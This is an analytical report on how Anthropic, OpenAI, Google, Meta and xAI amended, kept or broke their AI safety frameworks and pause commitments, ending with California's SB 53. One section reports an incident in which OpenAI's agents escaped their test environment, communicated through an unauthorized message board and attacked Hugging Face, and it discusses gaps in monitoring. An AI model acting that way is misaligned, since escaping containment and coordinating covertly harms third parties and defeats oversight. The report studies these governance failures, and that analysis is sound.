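|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Full tests every six months instead of three; fewer fixed testing methods; a broader competitor clause | A new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards | Which attackers the security standards cover |
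| 2.1 (March 2025) | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A new threshold for helping state weapons programs | The AI research threshold, now split in two |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | | |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Pause commitment dropped; some duties become recommendations to the industry | Regular Risk Reports, which also cover some internal models; public safety goals | Which promises depend on competitors |
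| 3.1 (April 2, 2026) | | | What counts as doubling AI progress; Anthropic's freedom to pause |
| 3.2 (April 29, 2026) | | The Trust can request outside reviews, approves the reviewers and gets regular briefings | |

Two later revisions are harder to classify. In version 3.3, from May 2026, Anthropic redefined its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", which could mean a stricter threshold or a looser one. By version 3.4, in July, Anthropic had added a second criterion for counting a model as "highly capable", based on the cost of replacing the company's researchers. The only criterion in version 3.0 was the doubling of AI progress. If the addition has any effect, it should make the promises in Appendix A apply sooner.

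Version 2.0 of Anthropic's RSP shows that even a reasonable change can weaken a rule. The first version required Anthropic to test its models every three months. Anthropic found that this schedule pushed teams to run tests often instead of improving them, and it had finished its latest round three days late. Version 2.0 doubled the interval to six months. The delay was trivial and Anthropic disclosed it, but the company still responded to a missed deadline by giving itself more time.

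The first RSP also required a safety margin. Anthropic's tests were supposed to give a warning while a model was still the equivalent of a sixfold increase in computing power away from a dangerous ability. Anthropic replaced this figure with a more general requirement to estimate how further progress would affect the results, on the grounds that the science of testing could not support such precise predictions. That was probably true, but outsiders can check whether a company kept to a figure much more easily than whether it made a sensible estimate. The executives who want to release the model also approve the estimate.

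In version 2.1, Anthropic gave up its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. That promise had forced it to plan ahead. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

### A footnote changed eight days before a launch

Version 2.2 amended one footnote and took effect on May 14, 2025. On May 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft. The ASL-3 security measures protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's filters.

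Before the change, the only insiders the standard expressly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee working for a foreign intelligence service. Afterward it excluded every sophisticated insider and every insider working for a state. It no longer required Anthropic, for example, to guard against a senior engineer who planned to steal the weights and sell them.

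Anthropic argued that the danger from biological weapons arises when many people can use an unguarded model. It thought a jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's filters, was more likely to cause this than theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. The point about likelihood is fair, but a single thief who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model.

Holden Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic on carrying out the policy, later wrote that people had disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought the company had to stop even technical employees with authorized access to the weights. He considered that unrealistic in the time available. If those people had read the old text correctly, Anthropic could have delayed Opus 4, released it in breach of the policy, or changed the policy.

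Anthropic called the change "a minor revision", and the rest of ASL-3 stayed in force. No public evidence shows that the launch date prompted the change. But the company narrowed a requirement about a week before it first applied to a released model, and the company's procedure let it do so without warning anyone outside the company.

### The February 2026 rewrite

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crosses if it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a documented case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

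Version 3.0 came out two weeks later without that threshold. The remaining threshold for AI research was much higher, since a model would have to be able to compress two years of AI progress into one to cross it. Anthropic hadn't declared the old threshold crossed, but it had already done much of the work that crossing it would have required by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Still, it removed the requirement when it was finding it hard to show that the requirement didn't apply.

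The biggest change was the end of the pause commitment. Anthropic also dropped its unilateral promise to protect its most capable models against theft by hostile states. It now recommends that level of protection, which RAND calls Security Level 4, for the whole industry. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy's list of risks without explanation, and that it also removed references to cyber operations.

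Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard it already had. It turned its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons into an explicit promise that doesn't depend on what competitors do, and it began publishing its reasons for going ahead with each generation of models. Williams and Freund found no other leading company that publishes such reasons in a structured way.

The directors elected by the Trust did not yet have a majority when the board approved the rewrite, so the decision did not depend on them alone.

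### Should Anthropic have dropped its pause commitment?

Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, led the work on version 3.0. He took much of the responsibility for the change and made the fullest case for it. His argument and Anthropic's rest on four claims, which critics can accept or reject separately.

**A company that pauses alone may do more harm than good.** Anthropic argues that careless developers would take the lead. Karnofsky added that some rivals would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that most people would see it as a false alarm because the evidence is inconclusive. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so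 long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A company that paused as soon as it could no longer rule out danger would therefore have little evidence to persuade a government.

Critics can answer that the old policy already had a competitor clause for this problem. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it could have kept the commitment until it did. Karnofsky thought that waiting would be worse, because using the clause at the last moment would have taught other companies that such promises lapse as soon as they become inconvenient. He also thought that staff would have been working toward two incompatible sets of goals in the meantime. These are good reasons not to wait if Anthropic was going to release the model anyway, but weaker ones if there was a real chance that it would have paused.

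Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real, but conclude that if only regulation can solve it, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. They think its efforts fall short of what its own argument requires.

**The old policy would have required safeguards that no company could build in time.** Karnofsky says Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed thieves by then without stopping development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. Anthropic cites RAND's view that the highest level of security, Level 5, is "currently not possible". This somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the standard Anthropic moved into its recommendations was mostly Level 4.

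Anthropic had left the later safety levels largely undefined, so it could have defined them in a way that made compliance easy. It chose not to because doing so would have gone against the spirit of the policy. That counts in the company's favor, since quietly reinterpreting the policy would have attracted much less criticism than openly rewriting it.

But the difficulty of the safeguards is not by itself a reason to drop the commitment. A promise to pause until safeguards are ready matters only when they aren't ready. If Karnofsky's forecast was right, the rule was about to require a pause that executives did not want. Whether they were right to remove it depends on whether a pause would have made the world safer, which is again the question about collective action.

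**Severe consequences distort a company's judgment of its own models.** Karnofsky described enormous pressure under Anthropic's old policy to conclude that its models lacked dangerous abilities. He did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions, but he expected the pressure to grow. Anthropic's difficulty in ruling out AI R&D-4 makes this easy to believe.

The same problem affects any rule under which people measure their own compliance. One solution is to have someone else measure it. Anthropic mainly chose to reduce the consequences of an unfavorable result, and it plans to add outside reviews over time. Its staff may now find it easier to write that a model is dangerous, but that finding no longer obliges the company to stop. Williams and Freund point out that if a company reports unacceptable risk and still defends a release, it will not cause the alarm that breaking a pause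 commitment would have.

Karnofsky regarded the 2023 version of Anthropic's policy as a first draft and was frustrated that people treated changes to it as dishonorable. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to amend the policy, and that it had always contained some exception for the behavior of other developers.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, and other critics objected that Anthropic's staff had presented the policy as a firm commitment. The company's own documents give them some support. When Anthropic broadened the competitor clause in October 2024, it wrote in its change log that it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Nothing in that sentence indicated that the commitment was a draft, or that a footnote made it depend on competitors.

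Karnofsky conceded much of this, including that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The two sides therefore disagree less about the text than about what Anthropic owed to people who believed it had made such a promise. Some of them may have taken jobs at the company or defended it to officials for that reason, and Anthropic keeps whatever it gained from their trust.

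### GovAI's verdict

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to the rewrite but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic could keep the commitment and actually pause, keep it and use the competitor clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option for its honesty.

They still thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level. None of these would have forced it to fall behind its rivals. The rewrite was therefore not the only alternative to an unrealistic pause commitment, and the argument about collective action doesn't explain why Anthropic left these promises out.

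Their overall judgment depended on how Anthropic would carry out the new policy and what other companies would do. They worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

### Is a promise that its maker can amend a commitment at all?

Usually, only the person who receives a promise can release the other from it. Anthropic made its promise to the public, which had no part in the amendment procedure. A skeptic could conclude that the RSP only described the company's current plans and was never a commitment.

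A rule can bind executives even if they have the power to amend it, because amending it can be difficult. Karnofsky began pushing for Anthropic to change its pause commitment in February 2025, and it took about a year of effort. Staff argued over the change, the board had to approve it, and the company lost the trust of some of its supporters. Executives would not have gone through all that to avoid a two-week delay, but they might well do so to avoid a pause of several years. The commitment could therefore bind Anthropic when obeying it was fairly easy, but probably not in the cases that worried people most.

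The footnote about insiders was much easier to change, though the same procedure applied. Few people outside Anthropic had been relying on it, so the company faced little more than some criticism for amending it.

A required notice period would have made a difference there. Suppose the RSP had allowed Anthropic to loosen a safeguard only 90 days after announcing the change. If Anthropic had announced the new footnote on May 14, 2025, it would have taken effect on August 12, and Anthropic would have had to release Opus 4 under the old wording or delay the release by 82 days. A company with a good reason for the change could still have made it, but not in time to help with a launch the following week.

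Karnofsky thought changing a policy should be somewhat difficult, though less difficult than he had found it. He wanted it to be hard to change a good policy for bad reasons, without making every change hard. Few people would disagree, but someone has to judge which reasons are good. If loosening a safeguard required the Trust's consent, and not just its advice, trustees with no financial stake in the answer could make that judgment.

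### OpenAI's revision and its delay in making another

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. Under the new version, release depends on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The old risk ratings already took safeguards into account, so the change did not clearly allow the release of more dangerous models, but it did replace a stated limit with a broader judgment.

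OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as one of its main categories of severe risk and added a competitor clause. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute saw that clause as a retreat from earlier commitments. But OpenAI also introduced a separate report on whether its safeguards work, so the people reviewing a model have more to examine than a score.

OpenAI's more recent problem is that it expected to revise the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold, but did not. It had not promised this revision, so releasing Astra first did not clearly break its rules. But OpenAI had to judge its most dangerous model so far under a version of the framework it had expected to replace by then.

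### Google's weapons pledge and Meta's new framework

Google's best-known reversal concerned its AI Principles, which are separate from Google DeepMind's safety framework. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, Google published a list of AI uses it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed the list on February 4, 2025. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

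Google's pledge was much clearer than anything in a safety framework. It had no capability threshold for executives to dispute and no competitor clause. Google still removed it after its leaders changed their view of military work, so clear wording did not protect it from amendment. The clear wording did make it obvious that a ban had been removed. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026.

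Google DeepMind has also changed its promises about dangerous models. The institute's panel concluded that the company had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Over the same period, the company extended the framework to cover manipulation and models that might resist human control.

Meta made a similar trade in April 2026, when it published its Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The panel thought Meta had backed away from its earlier pause commitment, but praised the new text for describing threats in more detail. Meta now uses scores on a set of hacking challenges to help decide whether a model's cyber risk is high, and has added a section on losing control of AI. It discloses no score for chemical and biological weapons that would trigger stronger safeguards.

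### The July 2026 study

In July, NPR stations carried WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a report on the panel's findings in the summer edition of the AI Safety Index.

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public documents. It also sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in six areas, using 37 indicators. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

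Five of the nine companies had published a safety framework. The panel found that four of them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause. It criticized the framework of the fifth, xAI, for not naming anyone to make the decisions.

| Company | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
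| Meta | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |

The count of four is rough, because the experts judged the overall direction of each company's pledge and did not tally how many provisions each had loosened or tightened. They also grouped together rather different changes. Anthropic removed its pause commitment, while OpenAI kept its promise to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards, but added a clause that could weaken other safeguards.

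According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and several of the experts share its concerns. These views probably affected how harshly they graded. They matter less for the finding about pause commitments, because anyone can check the old and new texts of the frameworks.

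WBUR's phrase "quietly backed away" fits some of the companies' changes better than others. Anthropic announced its rewrite and defended it in public, though its change log contained little detail.

The dates only partly support one expert's claim that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI added its competitor clause ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, so the rewrite can't have caused it. Anthropic's own competitor clause is a more likely influence, since it dates from October 2024, six months before OpenAI adopted a similar one. Meta's new framework fits the claim better because it came out six weeks after the rewrite, though Meta had probably been working on it for longer than that.

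An expert panel gave Anthropic the highest grade for its framework a few months after the company dropped the commitment that the panel most wanted it to restore. The panel gave it credit for detailed thresholds and outside reviews. A company can therefore make its framework more informative while removing the part most likely to stop a release.

The institute wants companies to restore pause commitments that don't depend on what competitors do. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced AI, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms others could verify. Neither company specified what would trigger such a pause, who would decide that the conditions had been met, or when development could start again.

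## When have companies followed or broken their own rules?

A company that can rewrite its rules may still follow them until it does. To judge each case, we need to know what the rule required, what the company would have had to give up to obey it, what the company did, and whether its executives wanted that outcome anyway. The last is usually uncertain, because companies seldom publish their planned launch dates or internal arguments.

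### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Under the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in force in May 2025, Anthropic had to apply its ASL-3 safeguards to any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain biological or chemical weapons. If the company couldn't show that a model fell short of this threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had this ability. In one trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63%, compared with 25% for people who had only the internet, though the margins of error were wide. Anthropic released the model with the ASL-3 safeguards, which it called a precaution.

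Obeying the rule was expensive. ASL-3 required filters that check users' questions and the model's answers. Anthropic's researchers had reported earlier that year that the computing power for one version of these filters added about 24% to the cost of running a model. The filters also block some harmless requests, which annoys paying customers.

Anthropic's early start on the work is the best evidence that the rule mattered. In October 2024 it published its plans for the ASL-3 safeguards, including real-time filters, later checks of conversations and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. It described the plans as non-binding. Seven months later the safeguards were ready when the model was, so there is no sign that the launch slipped. A rule can change what a company does without delaying a launch if staff start preparing in time.

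Anthropic's leaders had also warned about AI and biological weapons for years, so they would probably have built some filters even without the RSP. OpenAI took similar steps at about the same time. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company strengthened its safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High threshold for biology. Both companies had frameworks that called for such measures, but both also feared helping a terrorist and being blamed for it.

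The RSP probably affected the timing and strength of the filters more than the decision to have any. It had less effect on security against theft. As the previous section described, Anthropic narrowed the requirement concerning insiders eight days before the launch. On some readings, it could not have met the original requirement, though it did build the expensive safeguards that it could finish in time.

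### OpenAI slows work on Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards. OpenAI had specified none when it published the rule in April 2025, as AI Lab Watch pointed out at the time, and the framework still contained none in August 2026.

On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It announced this the next day and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. A White House official said that OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily.

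OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, described a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work on Astra. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, declared on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and released the model two days later.

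Whether OpenAI obeyed its rule depends on how one reads it. Some training and testing of Astra continued in August under the new controls. If "halt further development" means stopping all work until a Critical standard exists, OpenAI did less than it had promised. But the duty to halt applies to a model that has reached the threshold, and OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had reached it until September 1, by which time it considered the safeguards sufficient. On this reading, OpenAI did more than was required, since the framework called for extra caution in August but never a halt.

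The framework also did not define what counted as specifying the safeguards. OpenAI's executives could end the halt by approving a list of controls, and the company published such a list on the same day it announced the problem. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising measures it should have defined in advance. OpenAI could fairly answer that a list written in 2025 might have missed what it learned from the Hugging Face incident in July 2026. Still, a commitment to pause is much weaker if the people who want to resume work also set the conditions for resuming during the pause.

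OpenAI said that the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activities. Outsiders can't tell how much the measures delayed Astra's launch, because OpenAI had not announced a release date. Only four weeks passed between the first warning and the release.

The large run that OpenAI held back also seems to have been for a successor. In its September update, OpenAI wrote that it had delayed larger runs "for future versions of Astra". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the released model had already come out of the company's biggest training run yet, on more than 100,000 specialized chips. Holding back the large run, the most striking part of the pause, may therefore have done little to delay the September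 launch.

### Did the framework cause the pause?

OpenAI's executives had reasons to slow down besides its framework. OpenAI says the two-week pause came after the Hugging Face incident, and the pause covered models that nobody had placed at the Critical level. A company whose agents have just attacked another business would want to secure its training systems whatever its framework required. Sam Altman supported the slowdown in public. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI had "always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety.

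OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). That account gives the framework more of the credit, but a company would naturally rather describe a pause as planned policy than as an emergency.

Some measures followed the framework closely. Once OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended monitoring from training and testing to every use of the model with tools, and applied its strictest security requirements to all work on Astra. The incident probably caused the general pause in training, but the framework led OpenAI to treat Astra more strictly than its other models and gave it a reason to tell the public.

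A comparison with Anthropic is weak evidence that the framework influenced OpenAI. In the same month, Anthropic said it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. It had dropped its own pause commitment in February. Axios reported that Anthropic had also found its models had broken into real systems during tests, so both companies had received a warning. But OpenAI's incident was more serious, and that alone could explain why the companies responded differently.

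Accounts also differ on who applied the framework at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, weeks before the decision about Astra. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

### A test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed that a joint safety board would review powerful new models before either company released them. Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval, before the model's public launch in March 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disclosed this in The New York Times in June 2024.

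Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4. It then confirmed that small tests had mixed in results from an early version of the model, and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, though it approved them later. OpenAI answered more generally that it was proud of its safety record.

Obeying the rule would have delayed Microsoft briefly. The later approval suggests the board saw no great danger in the tests, but it also means that skipping the review had no lasting consequence. By the first section's reasoning, even a small gain is enough reason to break a rule when the expected penalty is close to zero.

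Microsoft ran the tests, so they are weak evidence about what OpenAI's executives wanted. What happened afterward is stronger evidence. According to an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, OpenAI's outside directors learned of the missing approval when an employee stopped one of them on the way out of a six-hour board meeting. Altman had not mentioned it there, and the directors could not penalize a breach they didn't know about.

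### The computing power promised to a safety team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to the computing resources it was promised and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike resigned that month and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman publicly agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI broke up the team. That summer Altman described the promise as devoting at least 20% of computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company.

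The new description changed both the amount and the recipient. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023. The original promise covered 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If the company had 400 units two years later, those 5 units would be a little over 1% of its computing power. A promise of 20% of all current resources would be far larger, but OpenAI could count almost any safety-related work toward it, including work needed to launch products.

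OpenAI's executives reportedly refused the team's requests for computing power, which is unusually direct evidence that they wanted something other than what they had promised. The company needed the same chips to train and run its products. The case against OpenAI still rests mainly on anonymous sources and on Leike, who had quarreled with the company's leaders. OpenAI could also point out that the four years had not ended and that it had set no yearly minimum. The promise was easy to escape because it set no schedule and named nobody to check the figures, and outsiders could not measure how much computing power the team received.

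### Late and missing documents

Google promised the White House in July 2023 that it would publish reports on the abilities and limits of significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, but did not publish a model card, which describes a model and its tests, until April 16. It published a fuller version later that month.

Google said the March version was an experimental release and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its commitments. Google said it was keeping them.

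Google's explanation is weaker because it opened the model to the general public within days, rather than limiting it to a small group of testers. If the company had already finished its safety tests, it could easily have published the results on time. If it hadn't, keeping the promise would have meant delaying the release by about three weeks in a very competitive market. By calling the release "experimental", executives avoided both publishing on time and delaying, without having to amend the promise.

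Elon Musk's company xAI missed a simpler deadline. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it joined other developers in promising to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. It published a draft in time, but the draft covered only future models, and xAI planned to release an updated version within three months. The update came out in August, more than three months late, and xAI does not appear to have explained the delay. In the meantime, it had released Grok 4, its most capable model, without publishing a safety report.

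Executives saved little by missing this deadline except a few employees' time. Nobody could fine xAI or stop a launch over it, and the company had less of a reputation for caution to protect than Anthropic did.

In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of the RSP's first year that listed four places where it had not met the full letter of the policy. Two were the late tests and the missing safety margin described in the previous section. Anthropic had also replaced some tests of a model's ability to work on its own, although one reading of the policy required it to amend the text first. Some other tests had left out basic methods for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it make several attempts and keeping the best.

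Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. The incomplete testing methods seem the most important because, unlike a test that came three days late, they can make a dangerous model look safe. The company said it had disclosed the problem in an internal report and had begun tracking such gaps.

Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a list of its own failures, which few companies do. But the people who ran the policy also decided which lapses to count and how serious they were. The company responded to three of the four lapses partly by changing the policy. It concluded that it needed more flexibility as well as better tracking.

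OpenAI disputes a similar accusation over the release of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

Cost alone doesn't predict which rules companies keep. Anthropic paid for expensive filters, which were a condition of a launch that executives badly wanted. Google and xAI were late with documents that should have been cheap to produce, but nothing they wanted depended on publishing them on time.

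### Who knew about OpenAI's agents, and when?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment during internal tests of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate without permission, and about 700 took part in the attack. The decisions staff made in the preceding weeks matter more for governance than the agents' methods.

The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from Not For Private Gain, which drew partly on OpenAI's technical report.

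| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team had seen an agent use an unauthorized message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not learn how significant this was |
| June 27 | Responders had linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests | They advised that stopping the tests "was not required" |
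| July 4–5 | The agents' activity had crashed an internal service | The security team opened an incident and began repairs |
| July 7 | The known weaknesses had been dealt with, but nobody in charge understood the earlier signs | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| July 16 | Hugging Face had announced an attack on its systems | OpenAI had not yet connected the attack to its own agents |
| July 19–20 | An alert had led investigators to the agents | Staff began stopping the tests and made the connection |
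| July 21 | OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible | It disclosed this publicly |

It isn't clear that anyone broke the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had a rule about large-scale internal use of models with High cyber capability, but a large set of tests may not count as internal use. The model behind most of the attack was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed at the High level. If the tests do count, OpenAI probably needed stronger safeguards than it had. Otherwise, the framework had a gap for tests in which staff encouraged models to use their most dangerous abilities.

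OpenAI described the problem as incomplete monitoring. It said it had good tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning but had not used them on these tests because it considered other activities riskier. It later found that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

If OpenAI had stopped the tests on June 27, it would have lost some results and perhaps a few days. There is no public evidence that an executive weighed that loss against the danger and chose to continue. The people who advised against stopping were responders, and the leaders who dealt with the July 5 incident did not know about the message board. The incident is therefore poor evidence that executives will defy a safety rule under pressure, but much better evidence that a rule does nothing if the people with authority to apply it never hear the relevant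 facts.

The decision to resume the tests is harder to defend. By then agents had disabled one of the company's own services, which was a reason to find out what they had been doing before letting them continue. OpenAI says the significance became clear only later, and admits that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals should have led to an earlier response. Not For Private Gain calls the attack foreseeable and avoidable, and quotes an OpenAI employee who said that related incidents had "been happening for a while". One team had seen two of the main warning signs in May, so the company could have investigated them without hindsight, but it needed a rule about whom to tell.

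OpenAI's public summary doesn't identify who approved the restart, and the safety committee's part in the earlier decisions is unknown. Forlini (2026) also noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not disclosed some matters as of late August.

OpenAI has since set clearer rules for when staff must report a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. For the most serious alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing by default, whereas in June staff needed a reason to stop the tests, makes it much less likely that a warning will go unanswered while people work out what it means. However, these are internal procedures, and OpenAI can change them.

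### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense concerned rules on how customers may use its models. The company had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million, but refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses.

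The department argued that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful operations. Anthropic answered that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI allowed surveillance on a scale that existing law had not anticipated. On February 26, a day before the department's deadline, Dario Amodei wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

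The government then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and designated the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department almost immediately and said the deal contained similar limits. Anthropic has challenged the designation in court, with mixed results.

Amodei defended the limits as his own view, and no public evidence suggests that he wanted to give them up but couldn't. So although few companies have lost so much to keep a written AI policy, the refusal isn't evidence that the limits bound him.

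The written limits may still have made the refusal firmer. Once the dispute was public, giving way would have angered employees and customers who had taken the policy seriously, which made the policy harder to amend. A future chief executive who cared less about surveillance would face some of the same resistance, but no such case has yet tested whether the limits bind.

The timing suggests that conviction was the main cause. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment on February 24, two days before it refused the Pentagon. The promise it kept was already hurting the company badly, while the one it dropped might have hurt it only in the future. Its leaders no longer believed that pausing alone would make the world safer, but they did believe in the limits on surveillance and weapons. Because the company controlled the wording of both rules, its leaders' beliefs explain the difference better than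 the wording does.

### Counting kept promises

Individual cases can mislead because critics publicize breaches and companies publicize compliance. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by scoring many companies against the same criteria.

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined 16 companies that had made eight commitments. They broke each commitment into specific actions and looked for public evidence that a company had taken them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

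A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company that scored zero may still have protected its models, and it might have good reasons not to describe its defenses in detail. The average also includes companies that mainly built products on other developers' models, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group. It is therefore a better measure of how much companies disclose than of how often they break promises.

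The main Seoul commitment, to publish a safety framework, is easier to check. Twenty companies eventually signed, and twelve of them had published one by late 2025. That is 60% compliance, without considering whether the frameworks were on time or any good.

Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored those twelve documents against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all the frameworks would have scored 52%. Common weaknesses included a lack of numerical limits on acceptable risk and of clear thresholds for pausing development.

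These low scores measure how far the written frameworks fell short of a demanding standard that the companies had never promised to meet. The researchers didn't score whether companies followed their frameworks, so a company could get 35% while complying fully with its own, and a high score wouldn't show that a company had complied.

Neither study was designed to measure whether a rule changed a decision. Suppose one company promises to do ten things it already does, and another makes ten promises that would each delay a product and keeps six. The first would score 100% and the second 60%, although only the second company's promises changed anything. Similarly, OpenAI scored 83% but also broke up its Superalignment team.

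Determining whether a rule changed a decision would require internal records that companies rarely release. For example, OpenAI's safety committee requested two delays, and the public learned of them only because the committee's chair had to answer questions in court.

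## Do laws make companies' published frameworks binding?

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large AI company for breaking its own published safety framework. Before the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, executives could break these frameworks with few consequences. The act made following them a legal duty but left companies to decide what to promise in them.

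### What California requires

The main duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A dangerous model that needed less computing would fall outside the law, and the legislature acknowledged that such models might require further laws.

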